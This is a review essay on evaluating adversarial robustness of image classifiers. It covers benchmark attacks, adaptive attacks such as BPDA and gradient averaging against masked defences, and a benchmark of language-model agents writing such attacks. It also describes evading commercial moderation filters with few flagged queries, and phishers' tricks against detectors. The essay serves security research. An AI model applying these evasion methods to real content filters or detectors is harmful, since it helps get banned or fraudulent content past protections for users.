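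Testing on fewer images increases random error. A quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set is 2,500 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points at 74 per cent robust accuracy, enough to change the order of two similar models. On ImageNet, Wang used 5,000 images. Amini and colleagues' model, which Wang lists as sixth on the leaderboard, scored 58.5 per cent, and Xu and colleagues' model, which Wang lists as first, scored 58.3.

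Wang argues that comparisons within the paper are still fair because every model got the same test. This is reasonable for two ordinary models, but Wang's defence replaces the last layer with one whose output can change abruptly after a small change to the image. A weaker attack may therefore overstate the defence's robustness more than it overstates that of the original models. Wang added attacks on substitute models to address this. Still, the half-point estimate comes from models with leaderboard scores, which the modified models lack. The smallest improvement on CIFAR-100 was 0.4 points, or ten images out of 2,500.

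### Attack ensembles for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, doesn't show how far its result is from that of the best known attack, and has a fixed design that users can't shorten or extend in a controlled way.

Their alternative combines minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. They first ran every attack on 17 models, with different starting points and target classes, and recorded the smallest perturbation found after every 10 queries, up to 1,000. A program then built a combination by repeatedly adding the queries that most improved the average optimality score per query, until it reached the limit.

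At a limit of 4,000 queries per image, the ℓ∞ combination uses 800 queries for FMN, 800 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The combinations for 8,000 and 12,000 queries extend the smaller ones, so a researcher can start with the smallest and continue the same run later.

Scionis and colleagues then compared the combinations with AutoAttack on 13 other models. In ℓ2, the 4,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of them. AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per image on these models for a single ε, but fewer than 4,000 on six of them.

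With 12,000 queries, the number of models on which the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack was:

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual ε | Average robust accuracy at the usual ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack was the better test in the most common setting, ℓ∞ at the usual ε. It did better on eight of the 13 models, tied on four and did worse on one. Its largest lead was 0.9 points, on an ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues.

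The ℓ2 result also needs some qualification, because none of the 13 models was trained against ℓ2 attacks. Twelve were trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ0 attacks. On the four CIFAR-10 models with ℓ2 training, which were among the 17 used to build the combinations, the 12,000-query version and AutoAttack agreed to within 0.1 points. The new method's advantage in ℓ2 thus seems to come mainly from models trained against other norms. On those models it can be substantial, with robust accuracy on one ImageNet model falling from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent.

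The whole-curve comparison also slightly favours the new method. AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest perturbation, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and interpolated linearly between the results. Many of the ℓ∞ scores differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and the interpolation could account for some of that difference.

A more serious limitation is that all the attacks in the new combinations need gradients, so they can't reliably test defences that hide them, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. Against k-Winners-Take-All, for example, the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks was the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

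### Rankings without a single ε

Scionis and colleagues ranked their models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 rankings, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ rankings.

Some of these changes in ranking are expected, because at a very small ε the models rank almost as they do by clean accuracy, and because the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained against different norms. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models whose order reversed only at budgets above the usual one, so most of the changes probably happen at smaller budgets.

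They propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing an ε. For each image, it takes the largest perturbation that any model in the comparison withstood. These distances give the robustness curve of an imaginary best defence. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under that one:

DOI = (area under the model's curve) ÷ (area under the best-defence curve).

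Take models A and B from the first section, and suppose their distances are for the same ten images in the same order:

| | Distances, in steps of 1/255 | Sum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 14, 20 | 72 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 11, 12, 12, 15, 16 | 71 | 0.87 |
| Best of both | 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, 11, 12, 12, 15, 20 | 82 | 1 |

The area is proportional to the sum of the distances, so model A's index is 72 ÷ 82. The two models' indices are almost equal, although A leads by ten points in robust accuracy at 4/255 and B leads by ten at 8/255. If A's last distance were 17 instead of 20, its index would fall to 0.87 and B's would rise to 0.90. This change to one image, at a budget about twice the usual size, would reverse the ranking without changing robust accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255.

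The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, a model by Gowal and colleagues has the highest index, 87.7 per cent. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its robust accuracy is 66.5 per cent, behind two models with 67.8. By the index, the same model ranks 13th out of 20 in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. The index therefore removes the need to choose ε, but the ranking still depends on the norm.

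The index also depends on which models are compared, because a new model can raise the best-defence curve and lower the other models' scores. Scionis and colleagues therefore published a fixed set of models for other researchers to use.

### One fixed test or a whole curve

A fixed test makes results from different years comparable. Mądry and colleagues' 44.04 per cent can appear in the same list as a new model's score because both come from the same attacks at the same perturbation budget, ε. Fixing the budget also prevents researchers from choosing the one at which their defence looks best. But developers can train for exactly that budget, and the leaderboard won't show how their models perform at any other.

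A curve of accuracy against perturbation size is more useful to someone choosing a model for a particular purpose. An operator who expects changes of up to 4/255 should compare models at that size, regardless of which leads at 8/255. Curves can also save computation when comparing defences. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's 4,000-query curve is below an older model's 12,000-query curve, the new model can't score higher in the 12,000-query test. A stronger attack might still break the older model.

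For a new defence, AutoAttack at the usual ε is a better first test than a minimum-norm attack, because it includes a gradient-free attack and its results can be compared with hundreds of published ones. If the defence passes, a minimum-norm attack can then show how accuracy falls as ε grows, using a few thousand queries per image.

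## Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, whereas a researcher writes an adaptive attack for one defence after studying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires the attacker to start after the defender has settled every detail, and allows the attacker to use all of those details within the agreed budget. If the defender then changes the defence, someone has to design a new attack, because the defender could otherwise patch the system against only the attack already known.

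### Finding the part that stops standard attacks

Earlier papers had mostly shown only the finished attack, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also explains how Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues developed theirs. They read the defence's paper and code, guess which part of the defence makes standard attacks fail, and test the guess with a small experiment. Then they write a loss that avoids the obstacle, run ordinary gradient descent on it, and revise the guess if the attack fails. They keep each attack as simple as possible because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail.

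One of their targets trains a network to place the features of each image, h(x), near a fixed centre for its class. The classifier then picks the class with the nearest centre. The original tests treated the negative distances as logits and ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap so wide that the loss was very hard to optimise. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy from 24 to 18 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and minimised

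‖h(x + δ) − μ_t‖²,

the squared distance to the centre μ_t of a wrong class t, trying each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5 per cent. The paper on the defence contains a lot of theory about the training, but the attack needed only the rule for making a prediction.

Sometimes an attack fails because of unintended numerical errors in the defence's code. Another defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes, and it kept nearly 40 per cent accuracy at an ε of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn any picture grey, so the attack must have been failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness. The defence's inventors had concluded from the same results that the attack was working, because accuracy fell as ε grew. The code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in a row, and rounding errors ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues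 removed the unnecessary steps and used the difference of logits as the loss. Together with restarts and a separate attack for each wrong class, these changes cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

### Gradient masking and two ways around it

Both defences masked their gradients. Adversarial examples still existed, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them. A masked gradient may be zero (as with rounding), numerically unstable, random, or correct only within a tiny distance of the image. Two standard remedies work for most of these cases.

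If one step of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace it with a differentiable stand-in during the backward pass only. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence applies a step r to the image before classifying it. The attack computes r(x) exactly on the way forward, but on the way back it uses a smooth function that gives similar outputs. For a step that cleans up an image, the stand-in can often be the identity function, since the cleaned image looks much like the original. The gradient is then

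∇ₓ J(r(x), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ J(u, y) at u = r(x).

The three-input linear classifier from the section on white-box attacks, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), could be defended by rounding every input to the nearest tenth first. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) still scores 0.5, but the gradient is now zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. If the attack treats rounding as the identity when computing the gradient, it gets (2, −1, 0.5) again. At ε = 0.16, FGSM then produces (0.34, 0.66, 0.24), which rounds to (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) and scores −0.2, so the label flips. Rounding raises the ε needed from 0.143 to just over 0.15, so it adds almost no robustness.

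If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over n draws of the randomness:

∇ₓ E[J_r(x, y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ J_{r_i}(x, y).

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over n random draws. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of n, so 40 draws reduce it to about a sixth of the error from a single draw.

An attack on ME-Net needs both BPDA and averaging over randomness, because the defence deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its inventors tested it with BPDA but did not average over the random deletions at each step. Under that attack, the model had 35 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered this to 15 per cent. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50 to 32 per cent, although the same network reaches over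 40 per cent with adversarial training alone. ME-Net probably made that model less robust because the attack used during training was too weak to find the worst inputs.

The result also depends on where the attacker takes the average. A defence called Mixup Inference blends the image with randomly chosen other images before classifying it. Its inventors ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left the model with about 57 per cent accuracy. But averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every PGD step, which left 43.9 per cent accuracy, close to the 42.5 per cent of the same model without the defence.

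Averaging gradients can help even if nothing in the defence is random. The loss of the k-Winners-Take-All network jumps whenever a tiny change to the image alters which outputs a layer keeps. The gradient at a single point reflects only the small region between jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

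Randomness can also let an attacker succeed just by submitting the same image repeatedly. One randomised classifier for handwritten digits mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time. At a 5 per cent error rate, submitting the same unaltered image 14 times gives a better than even chance of at least one wrong label.

### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

An attack on a system with a detector has to satisfy two conditions at once: the classifier gives a wrong label, and the suspicion score s stays below the alarm threshold τ. The obvious approach is to put both into one loss,

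maximise J(x + δ, y) − λ · max(s(x + δ) − τ, 0), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The second term becomes zero once the image's detector score is below the threshold, so the attack doesn't use its budget to lower the score further. Choosing λ is difficult because an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the combined gradient. If one term's gradient is much larger for a pixel, the other term has no influence on that pixel. One detector's inventors combined four such terms in an attack but set only a single weight, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the attack could ever satisfy all four.

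Copying a clean image avoids the weights. The Odds are Odd is a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how the logits change. Carlini-Wagner examples lie close to the decision boundary, so noise easily changes their label, while PGD examples have abnormally high confidence. The detector catches both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖²,

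where z is the list of logits. The altered image then has roughly the confidence of an ordinary picture of the wrong class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17 per cent of the examples, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4 per cent. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, fewer than the clean images it flagged by mistake.

A third approach satisfies the conditions in order. One defence has a separate adversarially trained detector for each class and consults only the detector for the class that the classifier chose. The attack in the original paper first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier calls a cat a truck, raising the dog detector's score has no effect, because the defence consults only the truck detector. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the target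 class in advance, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 per cent.

Their general rule is that a higher loss should always bring the attack closer to success. If it doesn't, even a perfect optimiser can fail, and more steps or restarts won't help. Tramèr's theorem on detection can show that a detector's results are implausible, but someone still has to write a suitable loss to find out how low its accuracy really is.

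### Three case series

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against ten detectors from seven papers. They report that a suitable loss for each detector was enough to defeat all ten, with or without access to the model. They concluded that the properties previously thought typical of adversarial examples were specific to the attacks used to make them.

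In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers at least partly bypassed all seven, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Their 2018 work introduced BPDA.

In response, more inventors tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, with the share rising from almost none of the defences in the 2017 series to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The 2020 series by Tramèr and colleagues is therefore the most informative. They took 13 defences from recent conferences, most of which had already survived an adaptive attack by their inventors, and reduced the robustness of every one below what had been claimed, without needing new techniques.

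These are the results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. The budget is about 8/255, except for Ensemble Diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Robust accuracy in the earlier test | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Fixed class centres | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
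| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One detector per class, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| One detector per class, used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

Some of the other results are measured by how much the attack must change the input. A defence against ℓ0 attacks was claimed to have over 75 per cent accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, but the new attack needed to change a median of only 14.8, about the same as for an undefended model. A detector in a speech-recognition system raised the median change needed from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

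Tramèr and colleagues disproved the published figure for each of the 13 defences in this series, but they say explicitly that some of the underlying ideas may have merit. Several of the models also kept substantial accuracy, so the common description of the series as 13 broken defences is a little too strong. In the rows where much accuracy remains, adversarial training accounts for most of it, and the idea the paper proposed often added nothing or made things worse.

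The teams that built 12 of the 13 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues published their code.

### Attackers who can't see the model

The attacks in the 2020 series assume complete access to the model, so they don't show whether the same defences help when the operator keeps the model secret. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests nine defences against an attacker who has some or all of the training images and can ask the defended model for labels, but can't see inside it. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels and attacks the substitute with six standard methods. This is "adaptive" in a weaker sense than in the 2020 series, since nobody studies how the defence works or writes a new loss.

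Mahmood and colleagues subtract the accuracy of an undefended network under the same attack. On each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points even at best. Four of the nine were also in the 2020 series:

| Defence | Attacker with full access | Attacker with labels and training images |
|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | detects 0% of attacks | average gain of 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST |
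| Ensemble Diversity | 0% accuracy | slightly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, about equal on Fashion-MNIST |
| Error-correcting codes | under 5% accuracy | usually worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, average gain of 6.8 points on Fashion-MNIST |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 0% accuracy without adversarial training | about the same as no defence, or slightly worse |

Secrecy thus protected only one of the four defences, The Odds are Odd, and only on one dataset. This is probably because The Odds are Odd can reject images. A rejected image comes back without a class label, so the attacker can't use it to train the substitute model.

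The largest gain came from BUZz, which transforms the image in a different secret way for each of several classifiers and rejects it unless they all agree. With eight classifiers, it gained 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Some of the researchers who ran this test had also designed BUZz, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Mahmood and colleagues left out query attacks such as HopSkipJump, on the grounds that a little randomness stops them. But five of the nine defences apply no random transformation to the input, and Tramèr and colleagues would have tried a query attack on k-Winners-Take-All. The measured gains may therefore overstate the protection against an attacker willing to send many queries about one image.

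### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification combines both obstacles, randomness and a step that is hard to differentiate. A diffusion model is a generative network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. The defence first mixes the input with random noise z,

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps before an ordinary classifier labels the result. With a = 0.9 and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The noise should drown out the perturbation while leaving enough of the picture for the model to restore. With too much noise, the model may restore a picture of something else.

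This seemed to work in early tests. But attacking the whole system requires the gradient through every denoising step, each of which runs a large network, and the usual way of computing it takes a lot of memory. Evaluators used approximations, and some of the gradients were wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) repeated the evaluation with correct gradients and enough random draws, the robustness collapsed. A separate study, *DiffHammer*, reached the same conclusion. Talluri's summary gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much robustness remained.

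The number of draws matters because earlier tests often purified each adversarial image only once. If an image fools the system in 30 per cent of runs, a single run will count it as a failed attack 70 per cent of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A defender can purify several copies and take a majority vote, which should suppress a 30 per cent failure rate. According to Talluri, the voting versions collapsed too. For that to happen, the attack must have made a wrong label the most common result, not just an occasional one.

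### Attempts to automate the work

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could automate them. The model gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and has to produce adversarial images. It succeeds if these cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research papers and 24 that Google researchers rewrote as exercises for students.

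Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but did much worse on the research code, where the paper gives its score as six in one place and nine in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on the research code, 11 of 51, or about 21 per cent. The agent worked in four stages, which show where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences that got this far | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to scores | 31 | 20 |
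| Get a gradient through it | 22 | 9 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 | 9 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 | 2 |

Half of the 40 failures came before gradients were an issue. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, largely because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When the agent did meet a masked gradient that looked usable, it never correctly identified the problem, and that diagnosis is the core of the method people use.

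The scores are well supported, since altered images either fool the model or don't, but they are harder to interpret as a measure of skill. Some of the defences may be robust, in which case even a perfect attacker couldn't score 100 per cent. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack doesn't definitively break the published defence, because they may have tested it with poor settings or in a simplified version. The results date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming, so 21 per cent is probably too low for current ones.

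Auto-ART takes the more conventional approach of screening a model for gradient masking and then choosing among more than 50 existing attacks. Talluri reports that the screening detects 92 per cent of masked configurations, or 11 of 12. This is weak evidence, because Talluri chose the alarm threshold to reach at least 92 per cent on the same 12 configurations.

Auto-ART's main warning sign of masking is an average gradient size above 0.1. A defence that rounds its input has a gradient of exactly zero, so this test would miss the most familiar kind of masking. Auto-ART also checks for a gap between white-box and black-box results and for the gradient's sensitivity to noise, and it flags a model when at least two of the three signals are present. A zero gradient is presumably not sensitive to noise either, so at most one signal would be present and the model would not be flagged.

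Talluri also reports a quick score that ranks ten leaderboard models much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (the published table gives 0.87). All ten are ordinary robust models, so the result doesn't show that the score can expose a bad defence. Although the paper's subtitle mentions "LLM-Driven Breaking", none of its six experiments uses a language model to break a defence. Auto-ART may be useful for choosing which standard attacks to run first, but there is no good evidence yet that it can replace someone who reads the code.

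### Cost, skill and the choice of targets

Some adaptive attacks need a huge amount of computation, and a slow defence can escape scrutiny because testing it would take too long. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All used 20,000 gradients for each of 100 steps, or two million per image, while AttackBench allowed enough passes for about 1,000 gradients. One version of ME-Net takes a second to process each image, and training it adversarially would have taken about ten years on a single processor, so Tramèr and colleagues left that combination untested.

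Getting old code to run is often the larger task. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitably varied papers with public code but could reproduce only 46. The others failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. If nobody can run a defence, its published accuracy may go unchallenged indefinitely.

The method also depends on judgement. Tramèr and colleagues expected the defence with one detector per class to survive until they read its inventors' loss closely. They built a complicated attack on another defence before noticing that a much simpler one worked better. However, skilled attackers do seem to find similar weaknesses, since another team independently published nearly the same attack on The Odds are Odd.

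A failed adaptive attack is strong evidence for a defence only if the attackers tried hard to break it. For the defence that kept 37 per cent accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and added ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. The defence was also simple, with no obvious source of masking. These are good reasons to think that its true accuracy under attack is close to 37 per cent, but someone could still find a loss function that makes the attack stronger.

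The choice of targets makes the overall record of defences look worse than a random sample might. Researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as publishable, so they attack eight, ten or 13 in a single paper, and a failed attempt to break ten would be harder to publish. In the 2020 series, Tramèr and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing the defences before attacking them and reporting every result. If the 13 had been a random sample, 13 failures would imply with 95 per cent confidence that at least 79 per cent of such defences had overstated their robustness. But the team chose varied ideas from three prestigious conferences and skipped defences they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list.

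The series also barely cover plain adversarial training, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes as robust in practice, though hard to scale and weak against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Carlini and colleagues included only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. A count of broken defences therefore gives a dozen failed ideas far more weight than adversarial training, which has lasted.

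## Deployed systems and the people who run them

Tramèr and colleagues had the code and weights of every defence they attacked. Someone attacking a commercial service usually has only an account with a limit on requests per second. The company may also change the model without notice.

### Tests on commercial services

The early tests were mostly demonstrations. The ensemble attack that Ilyas and colleagues cite was a 2016 test on Clarifai, an image-labelling service, in which 18 per cent of targeted examples transferred. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues showed that a targeted attack could work on Google Cloud Vision, which returns scores for only a few labels, but they gave examples instead of a success rate. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the few label-only attacks tried on commercial systems had used only three to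 five images each, because the queries cost money.

Newer tests are larger. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) sent transferred examples to four Chinese labelling services. These are some of the results, as the percentage of images that each service labelled correctly:

| Images | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei | Average |
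|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 81.3 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| momentum attack (2018) | 44.8 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| RAP (2022) | 22.6 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 | 27.3 |
| GRA (2023) | 25.3 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 34.2 | 22.9 |

All three attacks caused many errors, but the services got about 40 per cent of the images wrong before any attack. Counting every wrong answer as a success gives GRA a success rate of 77 per cent. If GRA never corrected a mistake, it turned about 62 per cent of the originally right answers wrong. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the service. The momentum attack is the weakest of the three on Alibaba and the strongest on Huawei.

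Other tests are too small to separate similar attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 images on Baidu's service and reports a lead of at least 5 per cent over rival methods, which is about three images. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which combines a substitute model with queries, reports 92 per cent success on Baidu, or 46 of 50 images. The true rate could plausibly be from 81 to 97 per cent. *GreedyPixel* (2025) shows examples of an attack lowering the correct label's score on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, sometimes to zero.

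*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests a label-only attack on services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, but compares it with only one other attack, ADBA, because calls to the services are expensive. It reports a success rate on Tencent more than 44 per cent higher than ADBA's, with fewer queries.

*Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026) tests services that filter harmful pictures: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch. It uses simple image transformations instead of optimised perturbations, which is closer to what someone trying to post a banned picture might do. According to its subtitle, these transformations "break" modern moderation.

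Together, these tests are good evidence that keeping a model secret doesn't make it robust. They don't reliably show which service is safest today, because a company can replace its model soon after a test, and people outside the company can't rerun the attack on the old one.

Services also limit how fast a customer can send queries, which slows attackers down but rarely stops those willing to pay. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists limits for Microsoft's Azure Face of 20 requests a minute for free use and 10 a second by default for paying customers. A HopSkipJump run of 9,000 queries would take seven and a half hours on the free plan and 15 minutes on the paid one. The label-only version of NES, which uses a median of 2.7 million queries, would take about three days even on the paid plan.

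### The cost of a flagged query

Most papers on query attacks count every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for bad content. If someone uploads a holiday photo to a social network, nothing happens. If the filter recognises an upload as pornography, the network may block the picture and suspend the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's cost as

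cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the model labels as bad. They ran existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and treated the image's original class as the flagged one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
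|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |

Counting only flagged queries doesn't change how these attacks rank, although it narrows some gaps. OPT needs more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones. Redesigning the attacks to avoid flags does change the ranking.

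The redesign changes the search for the decision boundary between the original picture, which the filter flags, and an altered one, which it accepts. Suppose there are 1,000 positions between them. A binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, about half of them flagged. A line search starts at the accepted picture and moves one position at a time towards the original. It may need 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. A two-stage search first moves in large steps until it triggers a flag, then goes back one large step and continues in small ones. It needs up to about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

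The best choice depends on how much more a flagged query costs. If an ordinary query costs 1, the approximate cost of each search is:

| Search | Extra cost of a flag: 10 | Extra cost of a flag: 100 | Extra cost of a flag: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary | 60 | 510 | 50,010 |
| two-stage | 83 | 263 | 20,063 |
| line | 1,010 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

OPT benefits most from this change because it measures the distance to the boundary in many directions, and each measurement can now be made with a single flagged query. HopSkipJump mostly checks which side of the boundary a point is on, and about half of those queries are flagged whatever the attacker does. OPT was the worst of the four ℓ2 attacks before, but with line searches it uses fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT.

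A redesigned HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues consider their ℓ2 attacks worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one. The line searches also send long series of nearly identical images, which a stateful detector might notice even if the filter accepts each image.

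RayS, an ℓ∞ attack, is a better candidate for real use. On the research models, its redesigned version needed less than half as many flagged queries as the original, but two to three times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues tested both versions on a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that a research model had classed as unsafe. The original needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the new version needed 79. If a platform closed an account after ten flagged uploads, an attacker using the new version would go through about eight accounts for one picture.

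A change of 32/255 is four times the usual budget and is visible, but the content stays recognisable. The commercial detector was much harder to evade than the research models. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is because it accepts only ordinary image files, so the attack couldn't use changes smaller than 1/255. The detector charged the same for every query, so the penalty for a flagged query is an assumption about the platforms that use such detectors.

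### What real attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, some of them from Meta and the security company Norton, looked for attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing pages, which imitate a known company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model's results were uncertain for some 9,000 phishing pages, which were sent to human analysts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

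PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a record from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, counts how often each trick was used. The most common were changing the style of the company name (25), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the company name (16). Others included using a different logo, stretching it or putting a pattern behind it. The counts total 147, so if they cover the same 100 pages, many pages used more than one trick.

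These attacks don't resemble PGD or the other toolkit attacks. A phisher who deletes a logo makes a large change to a small area, and doesn't need to know anything about the model to do it. The page can also look altered, as long as the victim still types in a password.

That last condition can work against the attacker. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 235 people a mix of legitimate pages, pages altered in the laboratory and real evasive pages from this collection. Another 235 saw legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. People recognised the real evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. Everyone knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) didn't tell their 126 participants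 that the study was about phishing, and some of the well-made pages fooled nearly all of them.

Later papers call the 9,000 pages "evasions" or "false negatives", which makes the detector sound worse than it was. The model had sent these pages for review. According to PromptRiskDB's record, other parts of the company's system correctly identified the phishing sites.

The sample may also miss the most skilful attackers. Draganovic and colleagues describe a commercial detector, probably the same one, that sends a page to an analyst only if its confidence that the page is malicious falls in a middle range. It treats pages below that range as harmless. A strong gradient attack could push the confidence that low, and the page would then never reach the analysts whose queue supplied the evidence. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer that "we cannot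 prove it (yet)". Companies also have little reason to publish successful attacks on their own products.

A larger study supports the finding that simple tricks are common. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) tested six phishing detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Removing the logo was enough to defeat detectors that identify a brand by its logo.

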